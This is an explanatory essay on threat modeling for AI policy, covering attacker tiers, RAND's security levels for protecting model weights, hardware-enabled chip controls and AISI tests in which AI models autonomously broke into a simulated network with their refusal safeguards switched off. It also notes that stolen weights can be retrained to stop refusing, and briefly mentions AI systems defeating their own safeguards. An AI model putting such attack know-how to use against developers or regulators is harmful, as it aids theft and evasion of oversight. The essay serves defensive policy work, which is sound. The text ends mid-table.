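# Adversarial threat modeling for people who write AI policy

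## What a threat model is

A threat model is a written statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, and which attacks the protection should stop. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, and the practice is now also used in chip design, courses for journalists and advice to governments on AI. An adversary is anyone trying to defeat a safeguard or a rule. They need not be hostile in any wider sense, so a company that wants to get round a regulation counts as one.

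*Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model as a description of the information, computing power, and control over parts of the system that an attacker can use against a resource. The model is meant to identify the threats that concern the designers and to explicitly rule out others, since nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough persistence and resources.

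### The parts of a threat model

People do informal threat modeling when they lock up a bicycle, which is why Freedom of the Press Foundation's *threat modeling module* starts student journalists with that example. The usual British advice is to spend about a tenth of the bicycle's value on the lock, or £40 for a £400 bicycle. The web essay *Threat modelling case study* points out that a used cordless angle grinder costs less than £100 and cuts any lock on sale, so it considers three imaginary thieves instead of following that advice.

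The opportunist carries no tools. He wants a ride home or some quick cash, and he takes unlocked bicycles, quick-release wheels and loose lights. In a city, one may pass a few times an hour, but any lock and a few bolts will stop him. A better-prepared thief carries shears, Allen keys and a spanner. He cuts cable locks and removes good saddles, so the owner needs a solid lock and has to secure both wheels as well as the frame. The professional has a grinder, a van and contacts who buy stolen goods. He wears a hi-vis jacket and will cut a lock in broad daylight if the bicycle looks worth it. No lock stops him, so the owner's only defence is to ride a bicycle too shabby to interest him. Indoor storage can even make matters worse, because a shared bicycle room in an office keeps out the opportunist but lets the professional fill his van in one night.

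The table fills in the parts of a threat model for the professional.

| Part | The professional thief and a £400 bicycle on a street rack |
|---|---|
| Thing protected | The bicycle, with its wheels, saddle and lights |
| Adversary's goal | Resale at a price that justifies the trip |
| Capabilities | Grinder, bolt-cutters, air-jack, van, buyers |
| Access | A public pavement at any hour |
| Knowledge | Which models sell, and where people park them |
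| Budget | Under £100 for the decisive tool |
| Time | Seconds per lock |
| Tolerance of being caught | High, if the bicycle looks valuable |
| Successful attack | He leaves with the bicycle or any part worth selling |
| Out of scope | Power tools; the lock need only defeat hand tools |

The last two rows are easy to leave blank. British insurers typically pay only when the whole bicycle is stolen, so an owner who loses a front wheel has suffered a successful attack by her own standard but not by the insurer's. Putting power tools out of scope means that the lock isn't expected to resist them. Professional thieves may still use them, and the owner must deal with that threat some other way or accept the loss. The row also helps keep the discussion realistic, because a curtain retailer that lists foreign intelligence services among its likely attackers will see on paper how implausible that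 is.

### A published specimen

OpenTitan is an open-source project that designs a root of trust, the chip on which the rest of a machine relies to check that its software is genuine. OpenTitan's *Lightweight Threat Model* fits on a couple of pages. Abridged and in plainer words, it runs:

- Assets: secret keys and settings on the chip or in external memory; the genuineness of the code on the device; counters that prevent a return to old software; the quality of the random numbers behind the encryption.
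- Attacker profile: someone with physical access, in the factory or in the field; a malicious owner who studies one device in order to attack others; someone who reaches the device remotely.
- Attack surface: the surface of the chip, its temperature and power supply, its interfaces (including those for testing), its documentation and design data.
- Attack methods: software bugs; a corrupt insider at the stage where each chip receives its own identity; reinstalling old firmware; side-channel analysis, which means working out a secret from the chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions; fault injection, which means disturbing the chip with a voltage spike or a laser until it misbehaves.

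The malicious owner is the entry in OpenTitan's threat model that matters most for policy. OpenTitan's designers assume that the attacker could be the person who bought the chip and can lawfully open it on a bench.

The document does not specify the attackers' budget or time limit, or list excluded attacks, so a reader cannot tell whether the chip should withstand a state laboratory or only a capable student. Other hardware projects describe attackers in more detail. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model* grades them by type of access, proficiency (from layman to expert), knowledge of the target and equipment. TKey's *threat model*, for a small security device, describes example attackers. One is a highly competent, patient conference hacker who may have access to a laboratory and wants material for a good talk. Another is a ransomware gang that wants money by the fastest route. The two may be equally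 skilled, but a defence that only adds weeks of work would discourage the gang and might make the device more appealing to the hacker.

### Why an adversary differs from an accident

Thieves adapt to a better lock, but rain rusts the chain at the same rate whatever lock the owner buys. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this difference between adversaries and accidents with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes it on arrival, and if noise has altered the text, the two numbers differ. The checksum doesn't protect against a person who alters the message, because that person can compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which is computed from both the message and a secret key that the forger lacks.

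*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, distinguishes Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by chance, from Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. One of its examples is a large British bank that encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframes were busy overnight. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He didn't have to break the encryption, because nothing on the strip tied the PIN to the account. He had gone looking for that kind of omission.

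Adversaries look for the easiest way in. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* note that few attackers will try to guess the key to a modern cipher by brute force, but if the whole system depends on one shared secret, theft and bribery become more likely. A lecture at UNC (2025) teaches this through an exercise about a house that only family and guests may enter. The burglar walks through the open door, the family fits a lock, and the burglar tries a window. Students then continue listing attacks in one column and defenses in the other.

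The same adaptation upsets the usual arithmetic of risk. A common formula for terrorism multiplies three quantities:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequence of success

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) objects that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which may include the defender's own estimates. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker has seen the ranking. He skips the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail, so he chooses the middle one. Whatever order the experts chose, the ranking becomes wrong once he acts on it, whereas estimating the likelihood of an earthquake does not change that likelihood.

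Their numerical example has two possible targets, say port cities A and B, and an attacker who can carry out only one attack. An attack on A has a 30% chance of success, and an attack on B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on one city, which reduces deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or spread defenses across both, which reduces deaths to 200,000 in whichever city is hit. If the attacker chooses the target with the better odds, he attacks B. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives in expectation, while defending both cities saves 480,000.

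Now the attacker investigates plan B beforehand and learns for certain whether it would work. There is a 0.6 probability that it would, in which case he uses it, and a 0.4 probability that it would not, in which case he turns to A. Concentrating on B still saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while thin cover saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender's initial odds are the same in both versions, but the attacker's investigation makes thin cover the better choice now.

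Not everyone accepts the objection. Ezell and colleagues, whose defence of the formula provoked the article, held that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and that attackers do not differ fundamentally from natural hazards in this respect. Rios and Rios Insua describe both positions. Brown and Cox argue from invented cases, and they concede that an analyst could represent the attacker's future knowledge with a decision tree or a game tree. This concession narrows the dispute. A probability of attack can be useful, provided whoever estimates it has first worked out what the attacker can learn and do.

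### Risk assessment, scenarios and red teams

That proviso separates threat modeling from risk assessment, which estimates how likely a loss is and how large. A threat model sets out what the opponent could do and can leave open how likely each option is. Car engineers use different terms for failures and attacks. In *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, hazards usually come from components that fail and threats from malicious attacks, though one analysis covers both. As Brown and Cox note, deterrence plays no part in risk assessment for safety systems, whereas a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by letting him know how good the defences are.

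A scenario describes one course of events. A vivid, well-researched scenario in which smugglers move chips through a particular port may persuade a minister to inspect that port, but the smugglers would then use another. A threat model would list what the smugglers can do and how much they can spend, so that the drafter could ask which routes remain after the inspections start.

Red-teaming means having people attack one's own system to find its weaknesses. It comes after the threat model, and designers need the threat model to interpret the results. OpenTitan's *Security* overview describes a project that derives security goals from the intended uses, defines the threat model from those goals, and then sets requirements for the design. A separate testing framework then carries out side-channel and fault-injection attacks on real devices. If two testers fail to break a chip in a week, the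 result is evidence only about attackers with similar resources, and the designers need the threat model to judge whether those are the attackers the chip must resist.

### The other meaning of the term in AI safety

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, applies the security meaning to AI, where a threat model describes the attackers, their capabilities and their objective. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI often use the term differently. For Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, a threat model is a story of how a particular risk plays out. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides the story into a development model of how people come to build very powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to existential catastrophe. DeepMind's AGI Safety team reviewed a number of these stories and sorted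 them by the technical cause of the disaster and the path leading to it.

A story of this kind doesn't need a human attacker. It may begin with a training process that unintentionally produces a system with the wrong goals. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) traces the split in meaning to two research communities. Security work mostly presupposes an adversary, while much of safety work deals with unintended harm. The paper adds that adversaries increasingly matter to safety too, and Rescorla calls the line between the two blurry. The meanings also converge if an AI system itself works to defeat its safeguards, since one can then ask what access, knowledge and time it has, as one would about a thief. But a policy writer who reads that a proposal's threat model is "loss of control" learns the feared outcome but not who would act or with what means.

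### Terms from AI policy

The hardest cases for the definition come from AI policy, and following them requires a few technical terms. A current AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts gradually during training. Rescorla puts the cost of initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting or running a finished model costs far less, so the weights are worth stealing. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it for other purposes.

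Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies. For instance, the US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a set size. Training at that scale takes specialised chips, and export controls are government rules that forbid selling those chips abroad or require a licence to do so.

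*Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) proposes building some of the enforcement into the chips. It relies on the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip that produces reports the chip's user cannot forge as long as the isolation holds. In remote attestation, this report is a cryptographically signed message that lets a distant party check what the hardware is and what it is running. Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

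CNAS warns that commercial versions of this technology do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the chip. A mechanism that works well for Google, which has no reason to attack its own chips, may fail against a firm that has smuggled chips past an export control and has both a motive to attack them and as much time as it likes. As a feasible next step, CNAS suggests tamper-evident hardware, which keeps a trace of any interference for an inspector to find. It treats tamper-proof hardware, which would prevent the interference, as a later goal.

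### Three hard cases

LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* reserves the word adversary for someone who breaks in intentionally. By that definition, an engineer who leaves model weights in a public folder by mistake is neither an adversary nor an insider, the term for a person who misuses legitimate access. The distinction matters in practice because operator errors, according to *Schneider on Security*, vary with training, competence and interface design, so a clearer on-screen warning should reduce them and keep reducing them. A colleague who props open a security door because the badge reader is slow is harder to classify. He means no harm, but he is trying to defeat a safeguard and will probably find a way around the next one too.

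Carelessness still belongs in the threat model because other people can exploit it. *Threat modelling case study* recalls a journalist who printed the password to a widely copied encrypted file in his book, apparently believing the password was temporary. Although he wasn't attacking anything, his mistake let anyone with a copy of the file read a quarter of a million American diplomatic cables without having to break the encryption.

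A firm that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose is harder to classify, because it breaks no law. Suppose a developer plans a training run to finish just below a reporting threshold. CNAS follows the convention of computer security and counts a company attempting to evade regulations as an adversary, whatever its other relations with the government. A firm that never wanted a larger run, however, is simply complying. To tell the two apart, the drafter can ask whether the firm's plans would move with the threshold. If they would, the firm is adapting to the safeguard, and the drafter should treat it as an adversary.

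The case also shows why the first row of the table matters. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity meter whose designers protected the value stored on each token but forgot to protect the tariff code. Fraudsters could make tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour that would keep a meter running almost forever. The developer below the threshold commits no fraud, but the rule has the same gap, because it protects a count of operations when the regulator wants to know about powerful models.

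A state that evades an agreement it has signed is clearly an adversary, but the usual threat models don't describe it well. Rescorla and Korver assume that an attacker controls the line between two computers and that the computers themselves are uncompromised. Once one of them is compromised, they write, protection becomes extraordinarily difficult, and designers can mostly hope to limit the damage. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) has since reconsidered that assumption for the internet. In a treaty, the signatory is like one of those computers. It owns the data centres, it knows the verification rules because it helped negotiate them, and it may control when inspectors arrive.

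The closest case in Rescorla and Korver to a state cheating on a treaty is a party to a contract who wants to escape it by claiming that he never signed. They found this problem hard because one side wants to prove something that the other wants to deny, which is also true of treaties. A cheating state usually wants to avoid being caught, because it would lose the agreement's benefits if it broke the agreement openly. CNAS distinguishes covertly adversarial settings from openly adversarial ones, and the state belongs in the covert category as long as it wants to hide its cheating. Tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections could deter it then, but they would do little if it stopped caring about being caught.

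## Attacker capabilities and budgets

A drafter who has to fill in the rows for capabilities, access, budget and time can start from the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how developers could stop thieves from copying the weights of their most advanced models. The scale has five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. An operation belongs to a tier if it is roughly as capable as the people listed for that tier in the table below would be with the time, money and equipment shown there.

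### The five tiers

| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, already in place | None beforehand |
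| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with far less expertise and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure, already in place | None beforehand for outsiders; significant access to sensitive resources for an insider |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
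| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in the same range of professions, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | The same state resources, plus access developed over decades |

Each tier includes the capacities of all the tiers below it. The budget covers only the current operation, not what the attacker built or bought for earlier ones. This makes a large difference at OC4, where a hundred people working for a year on $10 million have $100,000 each, enough for salaries and little else. Much of such an operation's strength must come from infrastructure that the state paid for long before.

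RAND offers the titles as intuitive examples, and the definition applies where the two disagree. The tiers therefore classify operations, not organisations. An attack by a capable hacker group belongs in OC2 when the group attacks at random or gives the target low priority. An intelligence agency that assigns one competent officer to a job for a few weeks, without using its special tools, is also running something close to an OC2 operation. A bill that demands protection "against nation-states" does not specify whether that means protection against one such officer or against a thousand specialists.

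RAND places insiders in OC3 because it judged that defending against them requires about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, although the specific measures only partly overlap. A disgruntled senior researcher may have no hacking skills and no money, but already has access that a syndicate would spend months trying to get. A company that prepares only for OC2 is therefore not prepared for its own staff, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

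### Older scales

Engineers graded attackers by capability long before the security of AI model weights became a concern. In 1991 an IBM team sorted the people who might attack its security hardware into three classes of increasing capability: clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. In 2013 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, used six tiers. Attackers in the bottom two exploit publicly known software flaws, those in the middle two discover new ones, and those in the top two spend years and billions of dollars creating flaws in systems that had none.

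Under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, an evaluator gives an attack separate points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it requires, and the total determines its rating. The evaluator can see from the points whether an attack is hard because it needs a rare microscope or because it takes six months, which a single tier number would not show. OpenPRoT's threat model grades attackers on similar attributes.

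### From tiers to security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and six were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers compiled 38 attack vectors from these interviews and published sources, ranging from guessing passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in and a military takeover of the site. They usually included a vector only if there was a documented case of someone using it against a real system. They also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

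The experts then helped score how feasible each vector was for each tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only widely available protections. If the vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as a hardened chip, the scorer assumes the company has it. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further attacks are needed to reach them. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, so it includes a judgement about motive.

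These scores are less precise than a five-point scale suggests. RAND describes them as a centre of mass of expert opinion, not a mathematical average, because some experts gave ranges or comments and most scored only a minority of the vectors. Where a tier contains different kinds of attacker, the score is for the kind best at that particular attack. A high score at OC3 may therefore reflect the abilities of an insider, a criminal gang or both.

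RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should withstand the tier with the same number. A defence against an attack first appears in the lowest level whose tier can carry out that attack, meaning that the tier scored above 1. Higher levels include it too, because the levels are cumulative. For example, if the experts score an attack 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, the defence against it appears in SL4 and SL5. The researchers adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds with the experts, partly to add backup defences in case one failed.

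| Level | What it should withstand | Examples of measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, basic security training | No number set |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, mandatory external security reviews | No number set |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Restricted software interface to the weights, insider-threat programme | Two |
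| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, isolation of weights while in use | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by top institutions (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network outside production use, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

RAND is more cautious about SL5, its highest security level. It says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that one "could plausibly" make that claim for SL5. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

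Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every tier up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against these eight. However, the experts agreed least about OC4 and OC5. They largely agreed on how feasible attacks by OC1 to OC3 were, and on the measures for SL1 and SL2. But some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on cutting the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

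Public evidence can't settle this disagreement. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, a count of public cases understates states' capabilities. But readers can't check the claim, so a proposal that depends on SL4 or SL5 relies on expert judgement much more than one that depends on SL2.

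AI companies had begun to match safeguards to attackers before RAND's security levels existed. According to RAND, company policies often defined risk levels by the threat actors a model should withstand, but had no concrete plans for the security measures. Google DeepMind's revised Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended RAND levels for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, calls for signatories to specify the threat actors their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code describes these actors in words rather than by tier number.

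Anyone who writes "SL3" into a rule has to decide whether it refers to the goal or to the list of measures. RAND presents its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every SL3 measure and still have its model stolen because someone had left an extra copy of the weights on a less secure machine. That company would have failed to meet the goal, but if the rule refers to the list, it can argue that it complied.

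### The same attackers and a different target

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applied the scale to a target that is harder to secure, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It left the five tiers unchanged, including their dollar amounts. It lists 44 attack vectors, most of them from the 2024 study. The six new ones include coaxing information out of a researcher in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former employees.

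The difference in size between the two targets explains much of the change. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. If hardware limits the outgoing connection to one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy one terabyte, which gives the defenders time to notice. A useful training trick may fit into a few sentences, and the same limit would not stop a researcher from revealing it in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that several attack vectors were feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

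Twenty experts took part in the study's May 2025 workshop, ten in person and ten remotely. They gave yes-or-no judgements on feasibility, which the researchers combined and converted to the five-point scale. A middling score may therefore mean that the experts disagreed, whereas in 2024 it was meant to indicate moderate odds of success, so individual scores from the two sets cannot safely be compared.

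The extension also makes the label "SL4" ambiguous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate security levels for weights and insights, and suggest that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Policymakers who require SL4 need to specify what the company must protect at that level.

### Repeated attempts and the price of the next attack

The feasibility scores describe a single operation, but capable states run many. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. If each operation has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

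1 − (1 − p)^n

If a defence stops 98% of operations, an attacker who tries 100 independent operations has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). To keep that chance at 10%, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success per operation to about 0.1%.

The 2% is invented, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that all 100 operations count against the same defender. A state has many targets besides AI companies, and if it aims only five operations at one developer, that developer's risk is about 10%. The 87% figure is right for a government that would consider a theft from any one of twenty similar developers, each attacked five times, a disaster.

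The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If every attempt relies on the same trick and the developer either has the weakness or doesn't, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, and the risk stays at 2%. Real campaigns fall between these two cases, because attackers change their methods after a failure and defenders learn from the attempts they detect. A drafter who quotes a success rate per attack should also say how many attempts to expect and how much they will differ.

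Analysts often measure a system's security by what it would cost to break in, but this can mislead because the cost depends on what the attacker already has. RAND's example of such a cost is $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. A criminal who wants to rob one company has to pay the whole amount, while a state that already has the tool pays only to use it again.

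Suppose one more operation takes $5,000 of staff time and carries a 2% risk that someone discovers and fixes the flaw, forcing the state to replace the $500,000 tool. The expected replacement cost is $10,000, so the next attack costs the state about $15,000, or 3% of the tool's price. A policymaker who relies on the full $500,000 to deter that attack overestimates the deterrent more than thirtyfold.

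Some attacks are expensive every time they are carried out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines attacks on chips with built-in controls. A state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam, but it would have to repeat the work on every chip, which Ansari considers economically implausible for thousands of them. The more serious threat from a state is a supply-chain compromise, in which someone plants a back door during design, packaging or manufacture that ends up in every chip in the production run.

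Suppose a laboratory attack costs $20,000 per chip and planting a back door costs $50 million once. For a hundred chips, the laboratory attack is far cheaper, at $2 million. The costs are equal at 2,500 chips, and for 10,000 chips the laboratory attack would cost $200 million while the back door would still cost $50 million. These prices are made up, but the pattern holds whenever one attack has to be repeated for each device and the other doesn't. A threat model for chips needs to state how many the adversary must defeat, because someone who needs one working chip to study will choose a different attack from someone who needs enough to train a large model.

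### What a single scale leaves out

Attackers differ in more than one way, but OC1 to OC5 compress funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into one number, as RAND concedes. The patient conference hacker in TKey's threat model may have the skills of an OC3 attacker and the budget of an OC1 attacker. An insider costs about as much to stop as most OC3 attackers, despite being their opposite on every other attribute.

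RAND defends its attacker tiers on practical grounds. Companies and governments want to require more security as models become more dangerous, and they need an ordered list of attackers to do that. The definitions are public, so a reader whose attacker doesn't fit can start from the nearest tier and adjust. This is a fair defence for the problem RAND set out to solve, in which an outsider or an employee steals weights from a company that wants to keep them.

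The categories fit much worse when the company itself is the adversary. A large developer that wants to hide a training run from a regulator may have thousands of skilled employees, billions of dollars and complete access to its own data centres. The access column has no entry for an attacker who owns the data centre. Someone who buys a chip and attacks it at home has a similar advantage in access over the OC1 amateur, even on the same $1,000 budget.

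Ansari uses a simpler scale that suits chip controls better. It separates commercial firms that want to avoid costs or reporting duties, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. All three may have physical possession of the chip. Firms will mostly look for weak points in software and licensing, non-state groups can also carry out selective physical attacks with commercially available tools, and states can use specialised laboratories. Ansari argues that controls should make evasion more expensive than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and ensure that tampering by states leaves evidence. The scale doesn't cover budgets or staff numbers, so it would be of little use to a company planning its network security.

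The country a developer is in can also change which tier of attacker the same defences will stop. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights without being noticed. A developer whose own government is willing to use its powers at home faces a harder problem, because that government can openly send officials in.

### When AI does the attacker's work

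A more recent objection is that the tiers count people, time and dollars, and AI changes what a given number of each can achieve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published evidence of this. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports a test on a simulated company network with stronger controls than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

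The models started with a connection to the fictional company's network but no login for its systems, and had to gain administrative control of the part that held the company's research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. An attacker with OC1's $1,000 could pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Run one after another, they would take a little over three days, which is within OC1's time limit. By contrast, AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

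This doesn't show that an amateur can now steal from an AI company. The simulated network was small, with no real users or cloud services. Its machines had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that helps protect passwords. Help Net Security notes that a mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the network may still be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the result as a lower bound, since larger budgets or human guidance could improve on it.

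AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A person with $1,000 and an ordinary account can't do that, but someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. A single theft by an OC4 operation could therefore strengthen attackers in the lower tiers if the thieves sold or published the weights.

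AISI has one example from outside a simulation. When it tested the security of its own computing environment, a model found a chain of steps by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data, for under £150 in computing charges. In the same project, using AI to read source code became the most labour-intensive approach, because it produced so many reports that the most experienced engineers had to sort the important ones from the noise. An attacker using this approach would also need a skilled person's time, which OC1 lacks.

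AI models are quickly getting better at cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measures how long a human expert would take to do the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February, AISI had estimated that this duration was doubling every 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. The tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. Still, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded on 73% of them. Most of this progress came after the May 2025 workshop that informed the feasibility scores of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

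Longer attacks cost more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI found an agent needs millions of tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes) for a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which works out at about $2.30 per million. At that price, a billion tokens would cost $2,300, which is too much for OC1 but within OC2's budget. This is a rough guide, because prices vary between models and a larger budget doesn't guarantee success.

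In earlier tests, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens used in an attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from OC1's budget to OC2's takes a little over three doublings, and going from OC2's to OC3's takes fewer than seven. These budgets are far above the $60 maximum for a run in those tests, so the pattern may not hold. If it did, an attacker who relies entirely on a model would gain only about twice as much from the $990,000 between OC2 and OC3 as from the $9,000 between OC1 and OC2. The tiers' success rates would then differ less than their budgets suggest.

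The best evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted a series of hacking challenges, half of them with access to AI. For complete attacks, the differences between the two groups were generally too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, and it helped novices most with the opening questions. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

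In the trial, people decided what to do and asked a model for help, and half of those with AI access met refusals. In the Zero Energy test, the model did everything itself, without refusing. The trial also used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all older than those in the December test. Its results are good evidence that those models didn't turn most amateurs into professionals, but they can't show what an amateur could do by handing the whole job to GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed.

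Policy writers can fit this change into the tiers in two ways, which lead to different rules. OC1 means an operation comparable to one amateur with a small budget. If a model lets that amateur perform like ten professionals, a writer who sorts attackers by capability will classify the operation as OC3, whatever it cost. SL2 then keeps its meaning but stops a smaller share of the attackers a company faces. A writer who sorts attackers by budget will still classify the operation as OC1, so the feasibility scores for OC1 have to rise and measures from the higher levels have to move down into SL1. RAND allows for this, since its scores estimate feasibility at the time of scoring and it expected some to change substantially.

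AI is unlikely to affect all columns of the table equally. It can replace some of the skilled people and reduce the time an attack takes, but it doesn't supply legal cover, a tap on a telephone network or an employee willing to take a bribe. Participants in the May 2025 workshop ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted staff, as the most serious threat to algorithmic insights. I expect the gap between OC1 and OC3 to narrow first, mainly for attacks on software.

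A rule meant to last several years can allow for this by describing the attack a company must withstand, giving the tier as shorthand, and setting a date for rescoring.

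## Attacker motives and the price of evasion

RAND's tiers describe what an operation could do, so a threat model also has to cover what the adversary stands to gain and lose. A developer with the staff and money for an OC4 operation will still fill in a government form honestly if it gains nothing by lying. If a different rule delays its next product by six months, the same developer has a reason to cheat.

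Attacks on security hardware depend on motive too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a proposed processor that would sit beside an AI chip and report on or restrict the chip's use. It considers six kinds of attack, from exploiting software bugs to stealing the keys that authorise devices, across four uses: domestic oversight, verifying a treaty, enforcing a treaty and protecting a developer's intellectual property. The chip's owner may be the attacker in the first three, but usually wants the processor to work when it protects intellectual property. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect existing security components to become much bigger targets once they help to enforce rules. A component may have a clean record only because it has never protected anything worth a serious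 attack.

### When evasion pays

An adversary who weighs only gains and losses will evade a rule when

V > C + pF

V is the value of evading, C the cost of evading, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. V includes everything the adversary would give up by complying, such as the profit on a product it couldn't lawfully build. F includes fines, prison and the confiscation of whatever the evasion brought in.

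Take a developer that could hide a training run by spreading it over several cloud providers under different company names. The figures are illustrative.

| | Rule 1: report the run | Rule 2: wait six months for a licence |
|---|---|---|
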